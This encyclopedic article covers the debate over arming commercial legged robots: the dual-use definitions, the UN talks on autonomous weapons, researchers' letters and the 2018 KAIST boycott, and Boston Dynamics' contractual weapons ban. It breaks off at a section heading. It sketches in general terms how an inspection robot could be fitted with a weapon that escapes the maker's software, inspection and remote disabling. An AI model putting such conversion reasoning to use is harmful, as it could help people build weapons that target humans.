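# Robotics companies, researchers and the arming of mobile robots

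## Why the same robot can serve civilians and armies

A mobile robot platform is a robot that moves itself on legs, wheels or tracks, sold as a base for other people's equipment and software. Energy companies use these robots for inspection rounds, builders use them to record progress on construction sites, and university laboratories write new software for them. Armies and police forces also buy them, and some owners have put guns on them, including on robots from the Chinese company Unitree. Robot makers and robotics researchers have argued for more than a decade about how to respond. Some have signed open letters, boycotted a university or written a ban on weapons into their sales contracts, while others sell openly to armed forces. Governments have mostly used export controls, and in 2026 the United States began to restrict foreign-made robots.

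Much of the difficulty in separating civilian robots from military ones comes from engineering, because an inspection robot and an armed robot can be the same machine with different equipment on its back.

### What the buyer gets

Spot, a quadruped (four-legged robot) from the American company Boston Dynamics, is a convenient example because its maker publishes detailed documentation. According to the product page, Boston Dynamics' *Spot*, the robot weighs 33.8 kg, walks at up to 1.6 metres per second and operates for about 90 minutes on a battery, and customers have more than 1,500 of them. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* describes twelve motors that drive the legs, two at each hip and one at each knee, and five pairs of stereo cameras that cover all sides.

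The onboard software handles walking, which is the hard part. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in legged robots generally. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial unit in the body measures rotation and acceleration. The control software works in layers. The lowest layer adjusts the motors roughly 200 to 1,000 times a second. Above it, a locomotion controller places the feet and keeps the body upright, running 50 to 200 times a second. Planning and navigation form the top layer and run under 30 times a second. A buyer can therefore leave the lower layers alone and write only the top one, for example to make the robot walk to a valve, photograph it and return.

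The buyer's program communicates with the robot through a programming interface, a published set of commands for controlling the machine and reading its sensors. According to Boston Dynamics' *Concepts*, the program can run on a laptop, a tablet, a cloud service or a computer on the robot's back. It needs only a network connection to the robot, such as a direct wireless link or a private local network.

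Equipment goes on the payload mount. On Spot, this consists of metal rails along the back and two ports that supply power and data. The product page gives a payload limit of 14 kg, while Boston Dynamics' support page, *Spot Specifications*, gives a recommended maximum of 20.43 kg. The company's *Payload Developer Guide* defines a payload as any device attached to the robot. The simplest kind is an inert object that is not connected to the ports or the network.

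Customers pay for this generality. Boston Dynamics tells them that they can equip Spot for their needs "no matter your application", and it offers the same robot to car plants, mines, universities and government agencies. Prices have also fallen enough that more buyers can afford these robots. Older electric motors needed heavy gearing, which left the joints stiff and vulnerable to impacts. Newer custom motors need little gearing, and the controller can work out the force at a joint from the electric current, without extra sensors. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) credits open-source university designs and inexpensive commercial robots with dramatically accelerating experimental work. Frey and colleagues put 2025 prices at $30,000 to $90,000 for robots such as Spot and Unitree's B2, with smaller quadrupeds starting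 at $2,700 and humanoids at $4,900. The strongest quadrupeds carry up to 180 kg.

The same generality makes it hard to limit how the robot is later used. In both a gas-leak inspection and an attack, the robot may walk to a chosen place with ten kilograms of equipment, point it at something and switch it on. If the maker removed the mounting rails or closed the programming interface, inspectors and laboratories would lose the features they bought the robot for.

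### Two meanings of dual use

Technology of this kind is usually called "dual use", a term with two meanings. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment. They say the office coined it in the 1990s to stress that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, the term now means technology with both civilian and military uses. In broader discussions of technology and society, it means technology that is meant to do good but could also be used in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

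Either meaning of dual use can apply without the other. A quadruped that carries water for an infantry platoon is dual use in the export-control sense even if nobody misuses it. Someone who uses the same robot to stalk a person has misused it in the ethical sense, although no army is involved. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the ethical meaning and add that military use is not necessarily misuse. On that view, a company can oppose weapons on its robots and sell unarmed ones to a defence ministry without contradicting itself.

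### From scout to autonomous weapon

Public debate about "robot dogs" in armies tends to run together three different things:

- An unarmed robot in military service carries supplies, looks into buildings or examines a suspected bomb.
- An armed robot under remote control carries a weapon, but a person steers it and decides when it fires.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

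A robot that moves autonomously is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. A quadruped that finds its own way across a field but can fire only when a soldier presses a button is still a remote-controlled weapon.

Diplomats have spent years trying to define exactly what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as one or more weapons, joined to other technology, that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. In September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told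 delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to adopt wording based on the purpose of its design, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A robot designed to inspect pipes and later converted into a weapon can therefore fall under the description.

Spot would need little modification to carry a weapon. Boston Dynamics prohibits customers from arming it, so this example is hypothetical. An army unit could buy a Spot and use its cameras to look inside buildings, with the robot in exactly the same state as one in a refinery. The unit could then fix a weapon to the robot's rails and give the soldier who fires it a separate radio link. Because an inert payload needs no connection to the robot's ports or network, the robot's own software need not contain any record of the weapon.

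The remaining step is to add software that reads the camera images, picks out people, steers the robot and operates the weapon. Reading images and directing movement are ordinary functions of the programming interface, and Boston Dynamics advertises that customers can have third-party payloads, such as a camera or sensor on an inspection round, trigger automatically during autonomous missions. The robot is under remote control as long as a soldier must confirm each shot, and it becomes an autonomous weapon once the unit removes that requirement. A bystander could not tell the difference. All of this can run on a private network that the maker cannot see.

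Frey and colleagues conclude that legged robots in combat need to operate without a human in the loop, because an enemy can jam radio signals, and a cable limits the robot's range and is open to attack. They are writing mainly about navigation, but jamming that cuts off the person who steers can also cut off the person who approves each shot.

A crude conversion is much easier than a good one. Boston Dynamics warns that tall or off-centre payloads may affect the robot's performance. More seriously, Frey and colleagues report that today's legged robots lack a semantic understanding of their environment, so they detect shapes and obstacles far better than they identify them. A converted robot could therefore kill people without being able to tell a fighter from someone who is surrendering.

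### Five points of intervention

Someone could stop or redirect a robot's path from the laboratory to the battlefield at five points: research and publication, sale, modification, export and use. Different people make the decisions at each point.

Researchers choose what to work on and what to release, but laboratory heads, funders, journals and repositories influence those choices. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that funders require a risk assessment, and that repositories ask users of high-risk code to identify themselves and state their purpose, as gene-synthesis companies already do. Biology's preprint servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, screen submissions for biosecurity risks, but robotics has no equivalent. The timing of such checks matters because nobody can recall a paper or a program once others have copied it.

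A robot's maker and its distributors can refuse to sell to a customer, forbid certain uses in a contract or licence, and respond to a breach by revoking access, withholding software updates or going to court. But the contract binds only the customer who signed it, not a thief or a second-hand buyer.

Modifications are mostly made by the buyer or a contractor the buyer hires, so the maker has to build in beforehand any influence it wants to keep. The options include geofencing (software that confines a robot to permitted areas), monitoring, and tamper-resistant mechanisms. These safeguards work best against changes made through the robot's own software. They can do little against a self-contained device mounted on the robot's rails, unless the maker learns of it and can disable the whole robot.

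Governments can require an export licence because an item is on a control list, or because of who will use it and for what. The requirement can also cover software and technical knowledge. Universities are not exempt, and Righetti and Boulanin expect that roboticists will at some stage have to assess whether export rules cover their own work. These rules do not apply to a robot that stays in the country where it was made.

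Once a robot is in military service, commanders and their states decide what it does. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should review an autonomous weapon's legality before adopting it, keep it under a responsible chain of command, and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. A converted Spot would need that legal review as much as a purpose-built weapon would, but an armed group with the same robot is unlikely to conduct one.

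### Objections to armed robots, and replies

Some objections to arming robots apply only to certain machines, but one applies to remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. Critics hold that military robots lower the psychological barriers to killing and the threshold for going to war, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow reports in his part of the review by Frey and colleagues. The natural reply is that robots keep people out of danger, which is also how Boston Dynamics presents the unarmed Spot to government customers. Both arguments start from the fact that a commander can risk a machine in place of a soldier, which may save the soldier but may also make the commander readier to attack. Which effect is larger probably varies by conflict.

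Other objections concern autonomous weapons alone. Ha and colleagues ask whether a system that cannot suffer and has no feelings should have the right to decide to kill a person. Defenders of these weapons point to results. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, Russia argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm. The two sides disagree about what matters morally. A sufficiently accurate machine would overcome the objection if only the number of wrongful deaths counts, but not if handing the decision to a machine is itself wrong.

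Ha and colleagues also ask who would be responsible, and who would be punished, when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, responsibility cannot pass to machines, and states and individuals remain accountable. This settles who is legally accountable, but it is less clear that a commander deserves punishment for an act that no one could have foreseen. The draft partly addresses this problem by banning the use of systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A converted commercial robot complicates the question further because its manufacturer, the contractor who mounted the weapon and the programmer may never have dealt with one another.

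The most specific objection is legal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC names civilians, the wounded and those who surrender as the people at risk. It sees much less danger in attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse such weapons, and that the weapons may spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. These concerns bear heavily on commercial quadrupeds, because a 34 kg robot that climbs stairs is far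 more likely to encounter people than tanks.

At the same United Nations meeting, Russia answered that humanitarian law already applies in full, that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria objected that a patchwork of national approaches would undermine the law. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. If the text keeps the present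 description of an autonomous weapon, it will not cover an armed quadruped that can fire only on a person's command.

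## Researchers' open letters and the KAIST boycott, 2014 to 2018

Roboticists first organised against autonomous weapons as individuals. In 2013 nearly 300 roboticists and computer professionals signed a petition by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) calling for a ban. In April 2013 activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Four public statements and one boycott followed between 2014 and 2018. All concerned weapons that attack without a human decision, and none ruled out an armed robot that fires when a person presses a button.

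### Clearpath Robotics' refusal

Clearpath Robotics of Kitchener, Canada, makes mobile robot platforms such as the all-terrain Husky A200. In 2014 it had 56 employees, and its clients included Google, MIT and the Canadian and US defence departments. On 13 August 2014 it published an open letter by its co-founder and chief technical officer, Ryan Gariepy, pledging not to develop killer robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which believed that no company had made such a pledge before, reprinted the letter in full in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014).

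Gariepy called for an international ban on "killer robots", which he defined as systems that can take potentially lethal action without a human making the final decision. Clearpath promised not to make weaponised robots that remove humans from the loop. It would continue to supply autonomous systems to its military clients, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue.

In the letter, Gariepy conceded that a computer might be less likely than a soldier to make rash decisions under fire, but he argued that a robot would not resist an order that was wrong or inhumane. He did not expect computers in the foreseeable future to judge whether a target was legitimate or whether force was proportionate. He also believed these weapons could lead their owners to value human life less.

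Clearpath wrote that it had more to lose than others from closing off whole avenues of research, but it kept its military business. The New Atlantis (2015) reported that Clearpath's clients still included various militaries and major military contractors, and Clearpath Robotics (2017) listed the military among its markets. Its promise did not rule out building an armed robot under remote control, or explain what Clearpath would do if a customer armed one of its platforms. The company did not address the arming of mobile robots more broadly until 2022, when it joined the robot makers' letter announced in Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022).

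### The letters of 2015 and 2017

Thousands of researchers joined the call for a ban in 2015. On 28 July, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced a letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had helped to organise. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the first signatories. Fourteen of them were current or past presidents of professional societies, including the main robotics society. By January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015).

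The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover armed quadcopters that search for people matching set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans make the targeting decisions for those weapons.

The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive materials that are hard to obtain. If one major military power pressed ahead with developing them, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They also wanted to protect their own field, because they feared that AI weapons would turn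 the public against it.

The argument from cost explains the urgency, but it also suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. Software that turns a remote-controlled machine into an autonomous one is much harder for inspectors to find than enriched uranium, and the signatories did not propose a way to find it. They also made no promise about their own research, and they left "offensive" and "meaningful human control" undefined, so a government could describe an automatic gun on its border as defensive.

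Company founders made the next appeal, which Walsh released in Melbourne on 21 August 2017. *Killer robots* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), a press release from his university, reported that 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries had signed. Gariepy signed first. The other signatories included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Esben Østergaard of the Danish company Universal Robots, and James Chow of UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoids. The published list includes no founder of Boston Dynamics or Unitree.

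The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) does not contain the word "ban", although the press release described it as a call for one. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release. The founders asked governments to find means to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects, and ended by imploring them "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". A founder could therefore sign without supporting a ban, and signing did not commit the founder's company to refuse any customer or contract.

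### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018 researchers put pressure on a single institution, KAIST, a leading South Korean research university formerly called the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. It had 60 professors working on AI at the time. According to a timeline from KAIST, it signed an agreement in October 2017 with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company, for an AI defence research centre. The centre's opening ceremony was on 20 February 2018.

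The dispute began with the press coverage. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported in the Korea Times that the partners would develop AI for military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official listed four tasks:

- a command system
- navigation for an unmanned submarine
- a training system for aviation
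- a technique for tracking objects

Jun also wrote that AI arms in general would search for and eliminate targets without human control, and gave armed quadcopters as an example. The boycott's organisers later presented the description of arms that search for and eliminate targets as a report of what KAIST itself was developing, but Jun's article does not support that. None of the four tasks was a complete weapon, although object tracking and submarine navigation could both be part of one.

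Walsh began asking KAIST about the centre in early March and received no answer. He then organised an open letter, which he released on 4 April, five days before government experts were due to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the roboticists Wolfram Burgard, Bruno Siciliano, Yoshihiko Nakamura and Benjamin Kuipers.

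In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), Walsh and colleagues said they would boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects. They did not ask KAIST to close the centre, end its partnership with Hanwha or stop military research.

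KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied the same day. In a statement reported in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), he said he was saddened and denied any intention to work on lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, but left out the command system and object tracking, the task closest to aiming a weapon.

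Walsh said that the reply left some questions unanswered and that he would consult the other signatories. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reported that KAIST announced on 5 April that it would continue both its work with Hanwha and its defence research. By then KAIST had removed the news of the centre's opening from its website. The signatories had also objected to Hanwha's production of cluster munitions. An international convention bans these weapons, but South Korea has not agreed to give them up. Hanwha Systems answered that another company in the group, Hanwha Corporation, made the munitions.

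The researchers ended the boycott after five days, on 9 April, the day the Geneva meeting opened. The announcement, reproduced in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), cited Shin's "swift and clear commitment". In June, KAIST held a workshop on AI ethics. UnBias (2018), a British research project whose representative spoke there, listed Walsh among the invited speakers.

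The dispute probably ended quickly in large part because the signatories asked for so little. Losing dozens of prominent researchers as collaborators would have hurt KAIST, which depends on international collaboration, while the assurance it gave did not require it to cancel any project it had announced. Still, the boycott produced a public commitment from a named institution about its own research, which the open letters had not done.

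Outsiders can do little to check that commitment. Neither the terms of the boycott nor Shin's published replies provided for inspections, a public list of projects or a definition of meaningful human control. Checking is also hard because the same tracking algorithm can follow a person for a rescue camera or for a gun, and a university may finish its part before an arms company decides which. Shin described KAIST's role as educating researchers and giving advice, which leaves the final product to Hanwha.

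KAIST's military research later grew. In 2019 KAIST won a seven-year defence AI centre, and two of its professors won a defence laboratory for groups of unmanned systems. One of them, Hyun Myung, also works on quadruped robots, and in 2023 he won a competition for autonomous quadruped walking. He then joined a new centre with Hanwha Aerospace, which The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* describes. The centre was meant to let military unmanned vehicles navigate rough ground, including when an enemy jams their radio signals.

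In July 2025 KAIST and the arms maker LIG Nex1 agreed to set up another centre, for autonomous defence systems. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*, LIG Nex1 was already working at KAIST's centre for military swarms on combat by mixed teams of people and machines, and on surveillance, reconnaissance and interception. None of this establishes that KAIST broke its promise. Autonomous weapons need navigation that survives jamming, but it is also useful for supply vehicles, and published descriptions of the projects do not make clear which decisions people would control.

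### The 2018 pledge

Three months after the boycott, the Future of Life Institute announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) in Stockholm on 18 July. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and they call on governments to adopt strong laws and norms against such weapons. By the time of the announcement, more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The organisations included Clearpath, Google DeepMind and University College London.

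The pledge rests on the moral claim that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and the practical claim that autonomous weapons would destabilise every country by making killing less risky and harder to trace. It is stricter than the 2015 letter in that it makes no exception for defensive weapons, but it provides for no monitoring of compliance and no penalty for a breach. If an army buys an unarmed mobile robot and converts it into an autonomous weapon, the pledge also does not specify whether the robot's maker has "supported" that weapon, so each signatory has to decide for itself.

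### Whether to take military money

The organisers of these campaigns did not oppose all military research. When the KAIST boycott ended, Walsh told Times Higher Education that AI had legitimate military uses and that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot" (*Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018). Some roboticists go further and refuse all military money, while others think there is good reason for roboticists to work on armed robots.

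Refusing military money is costly in legged robotics because military agencies have paid for much of the field. Ha and colleagues recount that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave every team in its Learning Locomotion programme the same small quadruped so that they could concentrate on software. The US Army also has a university research programme. Supporters of such funding can point to civilian results. Frey and colleagues credit DARPA's underground robot competition of 2019 to 2021 with helping to start research and commercial applications in forestry, agriculture and delivery.

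Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan who signed the KAIST letter, explains why he refuses military funding in an essay on his university website, *Why don't I take military funding?* In the late 1970s he had finished a doctoral thesis on how people form mental maps of their surroundings, and the only funding agency that showed interest wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target. He moved to medical AI instead. His wider reason is pacifist. He believes that military action creates new threats by harming civilians, and that nonviolent ways to resolve conflict protect a country better in the long run. On this view, it matters little whether a project involves a weapon, because the researcher is still helping an institution whose methods he rejects.

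Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology was also concerned about civilians but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of work for the US Army Research Office, he noted that human soldiers sometimes commit atrocities out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each lethal action against the laws of war and blocks those that break them. He argued that if such a machine could follow the law better than soldiers do, researchers would have a humanitarian reason to build it. He did not think that existing robots met this standard, and he preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban.

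Arkin's governor answers Clearpath's objection that a robot would not refuse an inhumane order, since the software is designed to refuse unlawful orders. Walsh's objection is harder to answer. He told Times Higher Education that any program can be hacked, and that "bad actors" such as North Korea would remove whatever safeguards the designers put in. Arkin's case therefore depends on the robot ending up with an army that wants to obey the law, since any other army could delete the governor and keep the rest of the research.

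Kuipers' argument has a different weakness, which is that a single refusal may not change which weapons exist, because another researcher can accept the declined grant. The KAIST signatories partly addressed this problem by acting together and withholding their cooperation from an institution that wanted it.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many researchers share either view. For *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), Lilia Moshkina and Arkin questioned roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and members of the public online. Respondents found armed robots less acceptable as control passed from people to machines. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most opposed work by their colleagues on lethal autonomous weapons, but respondents objected much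 less to other military uses, especially logistics. Clearpath drew a similar line in 2014. Both surveys predate the spread of cheap quadrupeds and humanoids.

Two recent reviews of legged robotics treat military uses differently. Ha and colleagues (2024) call autonomous weapons a "dangerous application" and regret that people have begun to arm quadrupeds. They quote a call by human rights advocates for a pre-emptive ban and urge their community to take an active part in discussions about regulation. They also repeat a warning about "ethics washing", in which companies and armies talk about ethics to protect their image but carry on as before. In a section on defence, Frey and colleagues (2026) describe military applications as one of the clearest paths to commercialisation for legged robots. They note the ethical questions and ask for international coordination on "lethal legged robots",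 but they do not call for a ban or advise researchers to refuse the work. The contrast may reflect the reviews' different authorship more than any change in the field.

### The demand for a treaty

Walsh credited the 2015 letter with helping to bring about formal talks at the United Nations. That is plausible, but governments had already held a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014, before any of these statements. The campaign did give roboticists a chance to speak to governments. Russell addressed the governments' meeting in April 2015, and Gariepy attended that year's talks to explain his company's position. In December 2016 the 123 states at the weapons convention's review conference agreed unanimously to begin formal discussions.

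The talks moved slowly from the start. The first session, planned for the day of the founders' letter in August 2017, was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions, and the experts met in November instead. After that meeting, Ray Acheson, who followed the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, said the consensus rule was the main obstacle because it let a minority block the large majority of states that were ready to act. Nineteen governments supported a ban in August 2017, and 22 did when the KAIST boycott ended. The page of the 2018 pledge listed 30, including China but not the United States, Russia or South Korea.

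The campaigners' count of 98 states in November 2026 included states that were open to negotiating a binding instrument but did not necessarily support a ban. The rule that Acheson described still applied that month, when the convention's members failed to agree on treaty negotiations. The expert group will be drafting until the end of 2028, so a binding rule under the convention is unlikely before 2029, about fifteen years after Gariepy asked for one.

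## Boston Dynamics: from military funding to a contract that forbids weapons

A robot maker can use its contracts to restrict what its customers do, without waiting for a treaty. Boston Dynamics has done this for Spot, although the US military helped pay for the company's early robots.

### Military money and three owners

Boston Dynamics left the Leg Lab at MIT to become an independent company in 1992, according to Huxiu's *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO，加速Physical AI商业化* (2026). It designed BigDog, a four-legged predecessor of Spot, as a robotic pack mule for DARPA, according to Robotics 24/7's *10 Ground Robots in Development and Testing for Military Applications*. The larger LS3 (Legged Squad Support System) had the same job, carrying equipment for soldiers on foot. The Next Web's *Spot the robot dog enlists in the French army* reports that the US military shelved the robotic mule because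 it was too loud for combat. Boston Dynamics also worked with DARPA on Atlas, a humanoid for disaster response.

BigDog and the LS3 were load carriers, not weapons, and an army could probably use a similar robot under the company's present rules. The company has therefore moved less far from its military origins than its weapons ban might suggest. The bigger change is in its customers, most of whom are now civilian.

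That change happened under three owners. Google bought the company in 2013 and said it would honour existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself. Huxiu compares Boston Dynamics in the Google years to a top research laboratory. In 2017, Google's parent company agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, which pushed for commercial products and started selling Spot. Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, took 80% in 2021 in a deal that valued the company at about $1.1 billion, and in July 2026 it moved to buy SoftBank's remaining shares. Spot's terms already banned weapons in April 2021, before Hyundai completed its purchase that June, so the ban dates from SoftBank's ownership.

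Hyundai's main plan for Boston Dynamics is to put 25,000 Atlas humanoids to work in Hyundai and Kia factories. But the company lost about 8.5 billion yuan between 2021 and 2025, according to Huxiu, and public agencies are a growing source of orders. The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025), a Bloomberg article, reported that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot. The Dutch defence ministry and Italy's national police used it too.

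### Government customers, but no weapons or targeting

Boston Dynamics says in its ethical principles that it will not authorise or work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or as "autonomous targeting systems". It also rules out uses that violate privacy and civil rights laws. Within these limits, the company describes serving US federal, state and local governments, and their allies, as part of its mission.

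The reference to targeting makes the policy broader than a ban on mounted guns. An unarmed Spot that chose targets by itself for a weapon elsewhere would be an autonomous targeting system, but one that sent video to a soldier who decided where to shoot probably would not be.

The company also screens customers. In a post about the robot makers' 2022 letter, which it led, Boston Dynamics said it works with prospective buyers to understand their plans and stays in contact after the sale. It requires public safety customers to outline their uses before it ships a robot, according to The Star. Screening can stop a buyer who openly wants an armed robot, but it does much less against one who lies or later changes their mind. In those cases, the company has to rely on its contract.

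### The lease, clause by clause

Customers can buy or lease Spot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (11 December 2025) give the company its strongest powers, largely because it still owns the robot (clause 2.2).

Under clause 8.2 of the contract, customers must not use Spot intentionally to harm or intimidate a person or animal, "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". They must also ensure that nobody else does, so a customer who lets a contractor mount a gun on the robot is in breach.

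The lease does not define "enable". A robot that carries ammunition or finds targets for a mortar arguably enables a weapon, but a customer could argue that the word covers only equipment that holds, aims or fires one. "Intimidate" is also broad. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police sent a Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The robot's operator told Bloomberg that the suspect was "stunned". Many people would approve of that use, but the clause, read literally, might forbid it.

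Clause 7.10 requires US public safety and law enforcement customers to adopt a policy on how they will use Spot and publish it before the first delivery. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponisation. The agency must also enrol in a training course. The clause sets no minimum standard for the policy, so a very permissive one could satisfy it. Foreign police forces and armies have no such duty.

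**Inspection (7.9).** Boston Dynamics may inspect the robot during business hours with ten days' written notice. That gives a customer plenty of time to unbolt a weapon from the mounting rails, so an inspection is more likely to reveal permanent alterations than an attached weapon.

Under Section 10, a material breach or an attempt to sell the robot counts as a default. Boston Dynamics can also act before anyone fires a weapon if it has credible information that a customer intends to violate an important term (10.8).

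**Cancellation and repossession (11).** After a default, the company can cancel the lease, demand the rent for the whole term and claim damages that include the robot's replacement value. It can also repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process". The clause requires ten days' written notice for all these remedies but also allows repossession without notice, so it is unclear how quickly the company could act. The power is useful against a private firm, but it is hard to imagine a manufacturer's employees collecting a robot from an army base without the army's consent.

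The lease normally stops either side from claiming indirect losses from the other (13.1) and caps what Boston Dynamics can owe the customer (13.2). Neither limit applies when someone breaches the weapons ban (13.3). The cap never protected the customer, so the practical effect of arming a Spot is that Boston Dynamics can also claim indirect losses, such as orders lost through bad publicity, though it would still have to prove them in court. The customer must also cover claims by outsiders, such as someone injured by the armed robot (12.2).

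### What changes when the customer owns the robot

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), which carry the same date, give the buyer ownership of the robot from delivery but only a licence for its software. The company loses the powers that came from ownership but gains an explicit right to disable the robot.

| | Lease | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the robot | Boston Dynamics | The buyer |
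| Weapons ban | Covers the customer's own use and use by others | Covers the buyer's own use |
| Ethical principles | No clause | The buyer agrees to follow them |
| Published policy for US police | Required | Required |
| Inspection | On ten days' notice | No right to inspect |
| Passing the robot on | Only with written consent | Restricted for academic buyers; software not transferable |
| Repossession | Yes | No |
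| Disabling the robot | No explicit right | Yes, after use as a weapon |
| Claims for indirect losses after a breach of the ban | Yes | Yes |

Some weaker remedies also remain. A buyer who arms Spot loses the warranty and must cover claims by third parties, and the company can refuse to make any more shipments to that buyer.

The right to disable the robot is potentially the most powerful remedy in either contract. If anyone intentionally uses Spot as a weapon, the software licence ends immediately and Boston Dynamics may switch off some or all of the robot's functions (11.1). Spot cannot walk without its software. The terms do not describe how the company would disable a robot. It would first have to learn about the weapon, and then reach a robot that may be on a private network.

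### A resold robot

Suppose a construction firm buys a Spot, uses it for two years and sells it to a dealer. The dealer sells it to a militia, which mounts a rifle on the robot's back.

The militia never agreed to the terms of sale, so Boston Dynamics cannot sue it for breach of contract. The construction firm did agree, but it promised only not to use the robot as a weapon, and it has kept that promise. Unlike the lease, the sale terms do not require the firm to ensure that others obey the ban.

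The company has a better argument over the software. Clause 11.2 forbids the buyer to transfer it, and the construction firm handed over a robot with the software installed. If that counts as a breach, the contract's limits on liability do not protect the firm. But the same terms expressly let academic buyers resell their robots after two years, which would make little sense if the new owners could not lawfully switch them on. A court might have to resolve the contradiction. The militia has no licence, so Boston Dynamics could sue it over the software or disable the robot, if it could identify the robot and reach either the machine or its owner.

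If the construction firm had leased the Spot instead of buying it, the firm would have had no right to sell it, and trying to do so would have been a default. Boston Dynamics would still own the robot and could demand its return from the dealer or the militia, even if neither had promised it anything. This could well work against the dealer, but a militia is unlikely to comply.

A contractual ban on weapons works best when the company can identify the customer and the customer wants to keep doing business with it. Boston Dynamics also supports legislation, which can bind people who never signed a contract.

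### Paintballs, a housing project and a military academy

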